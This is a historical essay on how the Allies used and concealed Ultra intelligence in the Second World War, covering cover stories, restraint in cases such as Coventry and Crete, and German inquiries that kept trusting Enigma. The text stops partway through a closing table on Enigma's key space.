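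In Axelrod and Iliev's formula, cover raises S, a secret's chance of surviving use, and so lowers the stakes threshold. With the ordinary die and S at 0.4, the secret was worth at most 5.77. Suppose that cover raises S to 0.8, equal to P, but that delays and extra flights halve every gain. The secret is then worth 6.25, and the owner should use it on every roll. Effective cover can therefore be worth using even when it greatly reduces the gain from each use.

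The rule against acting directly on Ultra worked only if commanders obeyed it, and enforcing it was the representative's hardest task. The NSA study calls the temptation to break it "well-nigh irresistible at times". Daily reminders and directives from above were not quite enough, and one representative put up a poster that reduced the regulations to five precepts. Representatives could monitor written summaries, but they could not check every tactical order. Lee's hide-and-seek players also had trouble passing up a visible prize, although they had less at stake.

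### Cape Matapan

The British were covering their use of decrypts before the 1943 agreement. In late March 1941, decrypts warned Admiral Andrew Cunningham, who commanded the British fleet in the eastern Mediterranean, that the Italian fleet was about to sail, probably to attack convoys carrying troops to Greece. On 27 March a British flying boat sighted three Italian cruisers, and their crews saw the aircraft, so the sighting could explain how the British knew the ships were at sea. Cunningham's battleships left Alexandria after dark that evening. The following night they surprised a group of Italian cruisers at close range off Cape Matapan, in southern Greece. Italy lost three heavy cruisers, two destroyers and about 2,300 men, and the British lost one aircraft and its crew of three.

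The risk was that the Axis would change the ciphers the British had read to get the warning, just as the fighting in the Mediterranean was growing. The flying boat was a convincing cover because the Italians knew it had found their ships. Cunningham did not have to persuade an ally that the risk was worth taking, so Matapan caused no dispute like those of 1943.

The decrypts, the sighting and the departure after dark are documented. A better-known part of the story comes from Cunningham's memoirs, published in 1951, when he could not mention Ultra. He wrote that he went ashore that afternoon with his golf clubs and a suitcase so that the Japanese consul, who passed on news of the fleet's movements, would expect him to stay the night. He then slipped back to his flagship. His account is good evidence of what he did, but not that the trick worked, since he could not know what the consul believed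 or reported.

### Convoys to Africa and the agent in Naples

From June 1941 the British also read messages enciphered on the C38m, an Italian naval cipher machine. The first of this intelligence to reach Cairo, on 23 June, concerned four liners that were to carry Italian troops to Africa. The reconnaissance rule worked well for convoys because an aircraft could search the expected route, where the ships' lookouts would see it and report it. The aircraft's crew knew only which area to cover. When British forces attacked later, the Italians could attribute the attack to the aircraft having spotted the convoy.

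The planners were less careful in March 1943. Decrypts showed that four merchant ships and a tanker would sail for Tunisia on the 12th and 13th. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in the Mediterranean, considered their cargoes decisive for the campaign. British forces sank the tanker and two of the merchant ships, but Gilbert finds that the planners had arranged too few sightings beforehand to give the Germans another explanation for the attacks. On 14 March another decrypt showed that the German air force blamed the losses on a breach of security.

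Weapons and Warfare gives a different version, in which the German navy became suspicious after noticing British warships in an area where they would have met a convoy if it had not been delayed. Their presence suggested that the British had read the convoy's timetable and did not know it had changed. In both versions, Churchill threatened to withhold Enigma intelligence unless commanders used it "only on great occasions or when thoroughly camouflaged". In effect, he set a higher stakes threshold for actions without cover than for actions with it. The Germans suspected a leak on this occasion but did not trace it to Enigma.

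In a popular story about Ultra that resembles this episode, five ships leave Naples for Africa at a critical moment, and the British sink them all with no time to arrange a sighting. To calm German suspicions, the British then radio an imaginary agent in Naples to congratulate him on his information, using a cipher the Germans can read. Gilbert's account also has five ships, too little cover and suspicious Germans, but two of the ships survive and the British send no message to an agent.

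The story of the congratulations to Naples is not absurd, since Boniface was an imaginary agent and USCIB lists reports from "manufactured" agents among the recognised methods of disguise. But those reports were meant for Allied readers, and this message was meant for the enemy. Without the signal itself or a German record of having read it, the story remains an anecdote.

### The quarrel over the U-boat tankers

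Dönitz kept his submarines at sea longer by refuelling them in mid-ocean from U-boat tankers. According to Weapons and Warfare, one refuelling lengthened an average cruise from 41 days to 62, and a second could lengthen it to 81. By May 1943 the tankers had completed 390 refuellings. Sinking one tanker could force several other submarines to go home early. Bletchley and its American counterpart often knew where to look, because U-boat Command announced the meetings by radio days ahead, and sometimes as much as two weeks.

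In April 1943 the Americans proposed to attack U-boats at their refuelling meetings. Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the Royal Navy, resisted. He argued that if Ultra failed at that point, Allied shipping losses would rise by 50 to 100 percent. The British had been nervous about such attacks since 1941, when their forces accidentally attacked two German supply ships that they had meant to spare. They were also using decrypts to steer convoys around the U-boats, which was much easier to hide because a submarine that missed a diverted convoy saw only empty sea. But the Germans chose refuelling points far from convoy routes and out of range of land-based aircraft, so an attack there would be hard to explain as chance.

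*Growth, Significance and Decline of the U-boat Refueling Fleet*, another chapter of the US Navy codebreakers' history, puts less weight on this fear. It finds that the main obstacle to attacking the refueling meetings before June 1943 was a lack of forces. That spring the Allies had one fleet carrier and one small escort carrier hunting submarines in the Atlantic, compared with five escort carriers in the summer and autumn. The two accounts are compatible, since Pound's objection was real but probably made little difference while the Allies had so few ships that could reach the meetings.

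The balance then shifted in favour of attack. In late May Dönitz withdrew his submarines from the North Atlantic, so losing Ultra would no longer have exposed as many convoys. The new escort carriers made a successful attack more likely. They also provided cover, because a submarine on the surface might plausibly meet a carrier's aircraft anywhere in the ocean. In terms of the formula, the immediate gain had risen, the future value of the secret had fallen, and the secret was more likely to survive being used.

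The first success owed a good deal to luck. On 8 June aircraft from the escort carrier *Bogue* damaged a submarine, U-758, and U-boat Command sent two tankers to its rescue. *US Anti-Submarine CVE Task Groups and The Critical Refueling Rendezvous*, also from the codebreakers' history, reports that the Allies had not yet read any of the messages giving the refuelling position of one of the tankers, U-118. On 11 June they read the order for the rescue, and direction-finding on the rescuers' signals also pointed to submarines in the area. *Bogue* went there expecting a line of U-boats waiting for a convoy. On 12 June its aircraft found U-118 instead and sank it.

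The British now accepted the American proposal, and at the beginning of August the Allies used a decrypt much more directly. American codebreakers read a message, sent about twelve hours earlier, that ordered the tanker U-117 to a particular area, and then another that ordered U-66 to meet it there. On 2 August the US Navy's daily report to its ships placed several U-boats in the area without naming a source. The next day's report attributed the position to recent direction-finding, so the orders given to Captain Arnold Isbell of the escort carrier *Card* contained a cover story. His aircraft damaged U-66 on 3 August and found it refuelling from U-117 four days later. They sank U-117, but U-66 escaped.

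From June to December 1943 Germany lost ten tankers and added three, leaving it with two at the end of the year. Sources disagree about how much Ultra contributed to these losses. The codebreakers' history describes radio intelligence as decisive in the great majority of the carriers' attacks on tankers. chris-intel-corner (2012) quotes the historian Clay Blair, who wrote that decrypts had helped to sink only two of nine tankers. Blair relied on a secret US Navy study from 1952, *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*. The disagreement may be partly over what to count, since "radio intelligence" includes direction-finding as well as decrypts, and the sinking of U-118 could be attributed to either. Land-based aircraft also sank four tankers on their way to or from port in July and August, which did not require knowing where the tankers were due to refuel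 other submarines.

Whatever the right number, the British were no longer reluctant. On 2 October the Admiralty itself asked the US Navy to attack a refuelling rendezvous north of the Azores. American aircraft found four submarines there and sank the tanker U-460.

### The killing of Admiral Yamamoto

In the same month that Pound refused to risk Ultra for the tankers, the Americans risked a comparable source to kill Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. In mid-April 1943 American codebreakers read a Japanese naval message with the timetable for his visit on the 18th to bases near Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, asked his intelligence officer whether Japan had anyone as good to replace Yamamoto. The officer thought not, and Nimitz approved an attack. Sixteen American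 fighters flew more than 400 miles from Guadalcanal, low over the sea, and met Yamamoto's party over Bougainville almost exactly on time. They shot down both bombers carrying Yamamoto and his staff, killing him, and lost one pilot.

The Americans risked losing their ability to read Japanese naval messages, which had helped them win the battle of Midway less than a year before. As cover, they spread a story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on Japanese-held islands, had seen Yamamoto board his aircraft at Rabaul. Checking the flight times would have exposed this story, because the fighters had so far to fly that they took off before Yamamoto did. The Americans left it to Japan to announce his death, which it did on 21 May, but talk of the mission spread quickly on Guadalcanal and reached reporters. Some later accounts say the British protested afterwards at the risk, which would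 fit Pound's attitude that spring.

The case for acting was that the timetable would be useless the next day and the target was unique, which made this a great occasion by any standard. But the operation was not thoroughly camouflaged. American codebreakers went on reading Japanese naval messages afterwards, more because of what Japanese investigators concluded than because of the coastwatcher story.

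### Small risks and long patterns

Good cover lowered the chance that any one action would give Ultra away, but the risk added up because Allied commanders acted on Ultra for years. If each covered action had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing Ultra, it would have only a 37 percent chance of staying secret through a hundred of them.

The chances were not independent, because an enemy could compare incidents. If an ordinary patrol finds a convoy one time in three, the chance of ten patrols in a row all succeeding by luck is about 1 in 59,000, so the series would look suspicious even if each sighting looked innocent. An owner can avoid this by also sending patrols where there is no convoy, but this uses fuel and time and sometimes loses crews.

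In the Atlantic, the Allies had a cover that could explain the whole series of U-boat losses as well as individual ones. On 16 August 1943, after the summer's losses, U-boat Command warned its submarines that carrier aircraft could "always be counted on" across a vast area between Gibraltar and New York, and that they probably carried radar. It cited repulsed attacks and the unexplained loss of several homeward-bound submarines. When carrier aircraft sank the tanker U-487 on 13 July, a convoy was also passing within about nine miles of the submarine's assigned meeting place, so the Germans had a sensible reason to blame the convoy's protection. The carriers and their radar were real, and the Germans were right about what had sunk their submarines, but they did not realise that decrypts had helped bring the carriers there.

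Ultra's survival is weaker evidence that the regulations worked than USCIB suggested. USCIB concluded that the regulations of the later war years adequately protected the source while allowing its fullest use, and claimed that the enemy had not even suspected the truth about the US Navy's Atlantic operations. But the German air force suspected a breach of security in March 1943, after British planners had neglected their cover, and Dönitz had suspected his ciphers as early as 1941. In both cases the Germans had noticed something real, and the secret survived because they settled on the wrong explanation.

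## What protecting Ultra cost

Commanders were not allowed to act on Ultra without a second source, so they sometimes had to pass up an opportunity. Forgone use is an action that a secret makes possible but that its owner does not take, in order to protect the secret. The cases with better evidence involved smaller losses than the one in popular histories, which say that Churchill let a city burn to protect Ultra. Historians can establish some of these smaller cases much more firmly than others.

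### Coventry

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers dropped 500 tons of explosives and 33,000 incendiary bombs on Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands. They killed 507 civilians and seriously injured 420, according to Gilbert (2008). According to a well-known story, Churchill knew from decrypted Enigma messages that Coventry was the target and withheld a warning so that the Germans would not suspect that their ciphers had been broken.

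The story goes back to three books from the 1970s, and *Myth* (McIver, 2002) shows that they contradict one another. Winterbotham, writing from memory, said that the name Coventry appeared in a decrypt at 3 p.m. on the day of the raid and that he telephoned it to Downing Street. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill had two days' notice. William Stevenson wrote that the intelligence chief Sir William Stephenson personally advised Churchill to leave the people of Coventry to their fate.

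Papers from that week give a different account. The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water”* reproduces an Air Staff note on what the British had learned. On 11 November the Air Staff heard that a German prisoner had told his room-mate about a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham, due between the 15th and the 20th. The same day another source, which McIver identifies as a decrypt, gave the code name of a huge operation, Moonlight Sonata. By the 12th, intelligence officers knew that the operation would have three phases at the full moon, that radio beams would guide the bombers, and that the Germans had several alternative target areas. They believed these areas were in London and the south of England, partly because a captured German map marked targets there. Bletchley's analysts doubted the prisoner's story because it was older than their other information.

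The best evidence for the popular story is a decrypt that reached R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist, early on 12 November. According to McIver, it indicated a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham, but it did not mention Moonlight Sonata and nobody connected the two. If so, Gilbert goes slightly too far when he writes that the decrypts gave no clue to the destination. The British had Coventry's name from two sources but did not realise that it referred to the raid they were expecting. This was a serious mistake in analysis, but they could not have chosen to sacrifice Coventry without knowing it was the target.

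Churchill's movements also suggest that he thought the target was London. Around midday on the 14th he read a summary that put it "probably in the vicinity of London". That afternoon he set off for a weekend in Oxfordshire, read the latest intelligence in the car, and told the driver to turn back because he expected a heavy attack on the capital. He sent the Downing Street typists home and spent much of the evening on the Air Ministry roof, waiting for bombers that did not come. His junior private secretary, John Colville, wrote in his diary that day that the Air Ministry was finding it difficult to determine the exact destination. That entry is much better evidence than Winterbotham's memory more than thirty years later.

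The government also acted on the information it had. At three in the morning on the 14th, the Air Staff ordered a counter-plan, Cold Water, which included jamming the beams, patrolling over German airfields, bombing the beam transmitters near Cherbourg and concentrating night fighters and guns against the raiders. When the beams finally showed that Coventry was the target, the Air Ministry sent eight bombers against the airfields and rushed in fire engines from the surrounding towns. About a hundred British fighters were in the air that night. These measures failed to save the city, but a government trying to hide its knowledge would not have taken them. Responding to the beams also did not risk revealing that Britain had broken Enigma, because the beams were radio signals that the British could detect directly.

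The historians Michael Howard (1976) and David Kahn (1977) rejected the story that Coventry was sacrificed to protect Ultra, both within three years of its appearance. Axelrod wondered whether Coventry was an example of leaders protecting a secret by not using it, but cited both historians for the view that the city was not deliberately sacrificed. The Air Ministry papers and Colville's diary support them, so Coventry's losses should not be attributed to protecting Ultra.

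### The supply ships of June 1941

After the capture of U-110 in May 1941, the Royal Navy hunted down the German supply ships that waited in the Atlantic to refuel U-boats and surface raiders. The South African Military History Society says about fifteen were sunk. According to an often-told story, the Admiralty decided to spare two, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, because it feared that losing every ship at once would make the Germans suspicious. Other British warships then came across both by chance.

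Germany certainly lost the two ships, but what the Admiralty intended is uncertain. A British interrogation report in the U-boat Archive lists them among seven supply ships whose crews British officers had questioned. According to a chronology published by Back to Normandy, both were caught on 4 June, the *Gedania* by a boarding vessel off the Azores and the *Gonzenheim* after an armed merchant cruiser and carrier aircraft had spotted her. The chronology attributes the interception of the *Gonzenheim* to Ultra, which contradicts the story of a chance meeting. A brief chronology is weak evidence of why a ship was where it was, but a list of sinkings can't show that the Admiralty meant to spare any ship either. The story is plausible and fits the Admiralty's later nervousness about attacking U-boat tankers, but settling the question would require the orders the Admiralty sent at the time.

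If the story is true, this is the closest Ultra came to the deliberate misses in Wang's model. The British intended to leave only two of about fifteen ships afloat, and in the end they spared neither. The plan would have failed because of secrecy itself. A captain who met the *Gedania* could not know to let her go unless someone told him, and an order to ignore a particular enemy tanker would have been very hard to explain.

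### Freyberg on Crete

Crete is the most serious candidate for a real sacrifice to protect Ultra. German parachute and glider troops landed there on 20 May 1941. The next day they began flying reinforcements into the airfield at Maleme, in the west of the island, and by 1 June the Allies had lost Crete. *The Fall of Crete 1941* (Bliss, 2006) cites official figures of 1,751 killed and 12,254 captured among the British and Commonwealth troops, excluding the navy's heavy losses. Their commander, Major-General Bernard Freyberg, had known the outline of the German plan for two weeks before the landings, including that it would begin with parachute troops seizing Maleme and two other airfields, Retimo and Heraklion.

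In *The truth about Crete* (1991), a letter to The Spectator, Freyberg's son Paul attributed the small number of his father's troops at Maleme to the rule protecting Ultra. By his account, General Archibald Wavell, the British commander-in-chief in the Middle East, told Freyberg about Ultra on 30 April and ordered him not to act on it without another source. On 11 May a staff officer brought Freyberg the latest intelligence and a reminder of the order. Freyberg warned in reply that he could not hold Crete unless the rule changed, because most of his men were along the beaches instead of near the airfields. Wavell replied on 13 May that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than risk Ultra.

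If that exchange took place, then to protect a source, the British knowingly accepted a greater risk of losing the island. But the evidence is stronger for some parts of the exchange than for others. Paul Freyberg had a letter of 8 May from Wavell which, as he describes it, shows that his father knew about Ultra and could not mention it to anyone else on Crete. He mentions no surviving copy of the refusal of 13 May. He heard the full story from his father shortly before the general's death in 1963, more than twenty years after the battle. He also had his father's reputation to defend. NZHistory's *The Controversies* describes how some of the general's subordinates attacked his performance at the time, and how British historians renewed the criticism after Ultra became public.

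Other evidence partly supports him. Gilbert also finds that the Secret Intelligence Service, which was responsible for Bletchley, warned Freyberg not to act without at least one other source. Lenihan (2016), in *The Battle of Crete 1941*, points to the official inquiry after the defeat. At Freyberg's prompting, its report mentioned an alternative deployment at Maleme that the defenders had never carried out. Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence, told Paul Freyberg that he thought the rules were, if anything, stricter in early 1941 than later.

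Ralph Bennett, who had written some of Bletchley's signals to Freyberg, countered that General Maitland Wilson had used Ultra without cover in Greece only weeks before, and that nobody seems to have forbidden it. On 16 May Freyberg circulated an intelligence report that followed one of the Ultra messages alarmingly closely. Stubbs, in *Indefensible?*, finds that Freyberg's orders of 3 May already drew heavily on Ultra, and that he also told Brigadier Edward Puttick, who commanded the Maleme sector, that day to strengthen the airfield's defences. Puttick made no significant changes in the next 17 days. When the Germans landed, only 620 of the 7,702 New Zealanders were defending the airfield itself.

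Freyberg's messages before the battle also fit poorly with his son's account. He told Churchill in early May that he was "not in the least anxious about airborne attack", and on 16 May he told Wavell that he trusted Crete would be held. A general whose superior had just refused him the one change he needed might have feigned confidence, but would more likely have repeated the warning.

Freyberg was probably under a general order not to act on Ultra alone, but it is much less certain that he asked for an exception and Wavell refused. The order probably did not prevent him from placing a few more battalions at Maleme anyway. His predecessor had named Maleme, Heraklion and the Suda Bay area as essential to the defence before any decrypt identified Crete as the target. Any competent general would guard an airfield against parachutists, so the extra battalions would not have shown the Germans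 that their ciphers were broken.

Historians cannot be sure that the extra troops would have saved the island. One proposal was to move a Greek force from Kastelli, 15 miles further west, to the undefended ground beside Maleme airfield. On 20 May those Greeks destroyed a detachment of 72 German paratroopers at Kastelli, who would have landed unopposed if the Greeks had been moved. The Germans gained Maleme after a New Zealand battalion withdrew overnight from the hill above it, wrongly believing itself too weak to hold it. Bliss blames the defeat partly on Freyberg's subordinates, and Lenihan argues that the battle would have gone the same way without Ultra. Lenihan's argument seems too confident, because the Germans came close to failing at Maleme on the first day and more defenders on the western side might have stopped them. Hinsley recalled in 1993 that people at Bletchley had felt very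 strongly that commanders misused their intelligence on Crete, but he added that they had possibly been wrong.

### Silence, vagueness and delay

Secrecy also did harm on Crete that involved no dramatic decision. Freyberg could not explain to his officers how he knew what was coming. A message of 19 May gave the next day as the date of the invasion. Lenihan finds that Freyberg did not pass this on, and on the morning of the landings many of his troops doubted that the attack would come that day. Some information never reached Freyberg. On 21 May Bletchley sent Cairo a report that the Germans believed the airfield at Maleme was usable and the ground to its west clear. A note on the signal said that Freyberg had not been informed, although the report might have been his first indication of what had happened there. Lenihan attributes gaps like this mostly to muddle, so they cannot all be blamed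 on secrecy.

Secrecy also made warnings less accurate. The fullest summary of the German plan went to Crete on 13 May, disguised as a digest of documents that an agent had obtained from German headquarters in Athens. It mixed information from decrypts with estimates by British intelligence staff, and Freyberg could not tell which was which. The summary forecast an invasion force of 30,000 to 35,000 men, including 10,000 by sea. About 22,000 Germans landed, and only two battalions set out by sea. Hut 3's officers were new to the work when they began sending signals to Cairo in March 1941. They were so nervous about their source that they averaged no more than one signal a day for the first month, and their careful paraphrasing of the German text made the signals less reliable.

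Protecting Ultra also caused delay. Churchill wanted Freyberg to have the full decrypts, but Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, objected that the enemy might overrun a headquarters so near the front, and threatened to resign. In the week after the first outline of the German plan, Bletchley sent Cairo several more detailed messages that apparently did not go on to Crete. One of them, on 10 May, mentioned gliders, which carried the first Germans to land ten days later. The officer who flew in on 11 May presumably supplied some of the missing detail.

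Menzies had good reason to worry. On the first day of the battle the Germans overran the air force camp at Maleme and captured code books. A few days later they intercepted a message to Freyberg that attributed its contents to a "most reliable source".

Delays caused by arranging cover are the hardest to trace. The reconnaissance flight over the woods near Marburg caused a delay of a few hours at most, and the German vehicles were still there afterwards. But when a target had moved on before the fighter-bombers arrived, the day's records would show an ordinary unsuccessful patrol, and nobody would have attributed the failure to protecting Ultra.

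Political leaders had to keep quiet too. In February 1942 three German warships escaped from Brest and sailed home through the English Channel, which caused great public anger in Britain. Churchill knew from decrypts that the ships had been badly damaged on the way. Gilbert describes how Churchill had to accept the criticism in Parliament and the press without revealing the damage.

### Why the cost is hard to count

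A decision not to attack may leave no record, whereas an attack produces orders, logs and casualty reports. This is particularly true when the person who made the decision could not write down the reason and had burned the message that prompted it. Most of the officers affected did not know that a secret was limiting what they could do, so they could not complain about it in their memoirs. Freyberg's case is unusual because he knew about Ultra, lost a famous battle, and had a son who wanted to clear his name.

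Historians can partly overcome this problem. Hinsley explains that they now know which decrypts reached which command, when they arrived, and what orders followed. The method works better for actions than for inaction. A commander who received a decrypt and did nothing may have been protecting the source, but he may also have lacked aircraft or disbelieved the report. In the case of the U-boat tankers, Admiral Pound's fear for Ultra and the shortage of escort carriers would each have left the tankers unattacked.

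The threshold rule depends not only on what was lost by not acting, but also on how much acting would have endangered the secret's future value. Hinsley cites a calculation that steering convoys by decrypts saved about 350 ships in the second half of 1941. If moving troops to Maleme had added a 2 percent chance that Germany would discover Enigma had been broken and shut the British out of its naval traffic for those months, the expected loss would have been seven ships. At 10 percent, it would have been 35. A better chance of holding Crete might well have been worth seven ships, and perhaps 35, but nobody could have made this calculation in May 1941, because the British only began reading the naval traffic with little delay in June.

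### What the secret was worth

Hinsley's estimate of Ultra's effect on the whole war is the most quoted. According to the British Academy's account of his career, he thought the war would certainly have lasted a year longer without Ultra, and perhaps as much as two. He expected that the German army in North Africa would have reached Alexandria, and that U-boats would have caused shortages serious enough to add a year. He did not think Germany would have won. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and after that Germany was at war with the Soviet Union and soon with the United States.

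John Ferris, who wrote the official history of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, told the BBC in *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that Bletchley was not the war-winner many British people believe it to be. Hinsley agreed, but he and Ferris differ over whether Ultra shortened the war by two years. In remarks published by MyJoyOnline, Ferris doubts that it did and says only that it probably made victory easier and quicker, because intelligence achieves nothing without the force to act on it.

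Hinsley's own evidence supports this objection. He credits the defeat of the U-boats in 1943 to long-range aircraft, better radar, direction-finding and escort carriers as well as to Ultra. Estimating how much longer the war would have lasted without decrypts means guessing how quickly the Allies would have built more of everything else once their losses rose. Hinsley knew the records extremely well, so his figure of one or two years is an informed guess, but the true figure could easily be a matter of months. Even a few more months of world war would have done far more harm than any forgone use of Ultra that historians have documented. Caution therefore looks reasonable in general, but a particular act of restraint was worthwhile only if acting would have made discovery noticeably more likely.

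### Restraint, unevenly applied

The record fits selective restraint much better than a policy of sacrifice. The British held back when they thought an action would point to their source, though in 1941 they often judged this inconsistently. In the same weeks that the supply ships were supposedly spared, the navy took a large and visible risk by sending three cruisers and four destroyers to capture the *München*, a small German weather ship that carried Enigma documents. After the Germans changed their settings in June, the navy captured a second weather ship, the *Lauenburg*, even though officers worried that two such captures so close together would reveal what they were looking for. Lenihan finds no sign of cover in either case. But Bletchley needed the documents to read the naval traffic at all, so the gain justified the risk.

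Distribution was just as uneven. Menzies resisted sending full decrypts to Freyberg, who was about to rely on them in battle, while Ultra also went to the British military attaché in Belgrade, who commanded no troops and later fell into enemy hands. On Crete, British troops landed on 16 May to reinforce Heraklion, one of the three airfields in the German plan. The rule did not stop them, because their orders predated the decrypts. The Germans could not know when the British had written those orders, and reinforcements at Maleme would have looked no more suspicious. If Paul Freyberg was right about the refusal, Wavell's headquarters judged the risk by the source of its own information when it should have considered what the Germans could see.

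## Why Germany kept trusting Enigma

German officers suspected many times during the war that Enigma was compromised. Historian Rebecca Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* describes how internal investigations repeatedly certified the ciphers as secure while the Allies broke more of them. According to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of the book, Germany's wartime code makers did not accept until 1974 that the Allies had broken Enigma.

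### Evidence from Poland

Some of the best evidence that Enigma had been broken came early. After conquering Poland in 1939, the German army found decrypts of German messages among captured Polish documents. According to Meyer's NSA study *Der Fall WICHER*, investigators then noticed that two mathematics students from Poznań had drawn exceptionally large salaries. Captured Polish cryptanalysts also told them that Poland had broken Enigma, but none of the prisoners explained how.

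The investigators found a real weakness. German clerks enciphered each message's starting position twice, which gave an enemy a pattern to work on. But exploiting it would have taken a special machine or a very long run on punched-card equipment, and the investigators doubted that the Poles had done either. The Poles had in fact built such a machine, the bomba. In 1940 the Germans changed the procedure and increased the number of plugboard cables from six to ten.

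This repair was sensible, and it let the Germans treat the Polish success as a past problem. When two Polish officers in a Hamburg prison camp volunteered in 1943–44 that Poland had read Enigma for years before the war, the Germans concluded that there was no current threat. But by then Bletchley's bombes were working from cribs (guessed passages of plaintext), so the repair did not stop them.

### The navy's inquiries

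In June 1941 the German navy lost several supply ships within weeks. An Admiralty communiqué, printed in the Waikato Times' *Vessels Sunk* (1941), said that British forces had "encountered" four of the *Bismarck*'s supply vessels after the action against her, as if by chance. Kurt Fricke of the German naval war staff argued that British ships' operations gave no sign that Britain was reading German messages. In September the Admiralty read radio messages in which three U-boats arranged to meet in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands, and it sent a submarine to surprise them. According to *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985), the navy evaluated its ciphers in October and found no problems.

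By early 1943 Dönitz had more reason to suspect that the Allies knew where his U-boats were. For two and a half weeks in January they found no convoys on the North Atlantic routes to Britain. In February, apart from chance sightings, only U-boats at the ends of patrol lines saw any, which suggested that the convoys were steering around the lines. Allied destroyers also came upon a U-boat tanker far from any destroyer base or normal convoy route. The navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was reading Allied reports of U-boat positions, and some were uncomfortably accurate.

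Dönitz asked Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, who ran naval communications and had judged Enigma secure in 1941, to investigate again. Weapons and Warfare sets out his reasoning. The Allied reports attributed U-boat positions to direction-finding. Papers from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port and whether they were heading for the North or South Atlantic. The British had only vague information about two groups of submarines, and Maertens reasoned that decrypts would have given them exact information. He thought that at worst the enemy had captured some cipher material and read a few messages. He proposed giving different regions separate keys.

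Allied discipline helped produce the first of these arguments, because the references to direction-finding were sometimes cover stories. The argument about vagueness depended on the assumption that anyone who could read Enigma would read all of it promptly, which Bletchley often could not do.

Dönitz accepted the verdict, apart from "two or three doubtful cases", but he remained uneasy. On 27 April the Allies reported five U-boats in an area where none had used its radio for several days, so they could not have located the boats by taking fresh bearings on their signals. A few days later Dönitz dismissed Maertens, partly for other reasons, and promoted Maertens's chief of staff, Ludwig Stummel, who also maintained that Enigma was unbreakable.

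On 10 August 1943 the German navy received a report through Switzerland which said that the Allies had been reading orders to U-boats for several months. The report attributed this to a Swiss-American in a high position in the US Navy Department, whom German military intelligence considered its best agent in Washington, according to Meyer. The navy had also noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every one of its meetings at sea in early August. According to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* (2014), the cipher security department ruled out continuous reading but said the enemy might have recovered cipher papers from a sunken U-boat.

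So the navy sent out a keyword, "Andromeda". Under this system, officers opened a sealed envelope containing another word and used its letters to work out how far to shift the day's rotor numbers, ring positions and plugboard pairs. An enemy with a captured key list would have had to try 8 rotor orders and 26 plugboard arrangements, or 208 combinations. That would have inconvenienced someone relying on a stolen list, but it offered little protection against codebreakers who were working out the settings from the messages themselves.

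The worst scare came in March 1944. The Allies had sunk the tanker *Charlotte Schliemann* in the Indian Ocean a month earlier, and on 12 March they sank another, the *Brake*, before she had finished supplying U-532. The submarine's commander, who had also been the last to see the *Schliemann*, signalled that the supply meetings had presumably been "systematically compromised". Within 48 hours U-boat Command was sending emergency Enigma settings based on the names of crew members, whom it identified only by service number. Only the submarines due at a meeting could then read its location.

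*German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of the US Navy codebreakers' history, judges that these changes were aimed at captured papers and loose talk and did not work against cryptanalysis. German investigators then examined the radio traffic around the meeting places, the faint signals from radio receivers, and the quality of Allied radar. They apparently concluded that direction-finding and analysis could have located the tankers without codebreaking. The Allies learned of this conclusion from German naval attaché messages.

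### Explanations that were partly true

In *Search for Security*, Ratcliff argues that the naval investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider rather obvious signs that Enigma was compromised. They blamed Allied agents and, most of all, superior Allied radar and location technology. Ratcliff's criticism of their methods is fair, but the investigators had good evidence for each explanation.

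On 2 February 1943 the Germans recovered a new type of radar from a British bomber shot down at Rotterdam. The U-boats' warning receivers could not detect its 9.7-centimetre signal because they were tuned to much longer waves. British aircraft were already using the radar to surprise submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The carrier patrols that U-boat Command blamed that summer were real too.

Direction-finding could explain even very accurate Allied estimates of a U-boat's position. In late March 1944 the B-Dienst decrypted an Allied estimate of the position of U-843, which the Americans had carelessly taken from a report based on Ultra. U-boat Command asked the captain when and where the enemy had seen him. He knew only of sightings by neutrals weeks earlier. But he had sent a radio message on 24 March, and good bearings on it would have produced the same estimate.

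The German navy favoured the theory that any British reading of Enigma depended on captured papers. For 1941 this was largely right, since the British had relied on papers from U-110 and the weather ships. But the navy wrongly assumed that once the captured keys expired, the British could no longer read its messages.

The losses had many causes, so their pattern was irregular. The US Navy's codebreakers reviewed 48 major U-boat meetings held between September 1943 and March 1944 to see what the Germans might have noticed, and found that submarines had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. The victim in Wang's model tolerates her opponent's success up to a fixed limit, but the German navy had to expect more losses whenever Allied radar and air cover improved.

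But none of these explanations ruled out codebreaking. Radar could explain how an aircraft found a submarine that was already nearby, but not why Allied forces were searching a remote part of the Indian Ocean at the right time. The investigators tended to stop once they found a possible cause. They would have done better to collect the incidents that the other causes explained badly, such as Dönitz's doubtful cases.

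### Counting settings instead of attacking the cipher

The German navy could have had its own experts try to break Enigma instead of guessing about the enemy's sources. It relied on the machine's enormous number of possible settings. In *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, Ratcliff (2003) blames such figures for German confidence and criticises the Germans for neglecting the practical mathematics of cipher machines.

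*German Naval Ciphers*, an American study dated 1944 whose text continues past the German surrender, shows that the number of possible settings was a poor measure of Enigma's security. An enemy who knew the rotors' wiring still faced about 9 × 10²² possible ways of enciphering a message on the four-rotor naval machine. (Wilcox's far larger figure assumes that the enemy does not know the wiring.) But the plugboard accounted for most of that number, and its symmetry allowed the Allies to build a circuit that tested all its connections almost instantly for each rotor position.

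German habits reduced the work further. The navy kept the same reflector and fourth rotor for a month at a time. The clerks who listed the rotor orders avoided repetitions that random choice would have produced. American codebreakers had noticed this by November 1943 and used it to halve their work. For short signals, the fourth rotor added nothing to the work because the Germans always left one ring at A. The totals in the table are products of the study's figures.

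| What the codebreakers could exploit | Possibilities left to search |
|---|---|
| Known rotor wiring | about 9 × 10²² |
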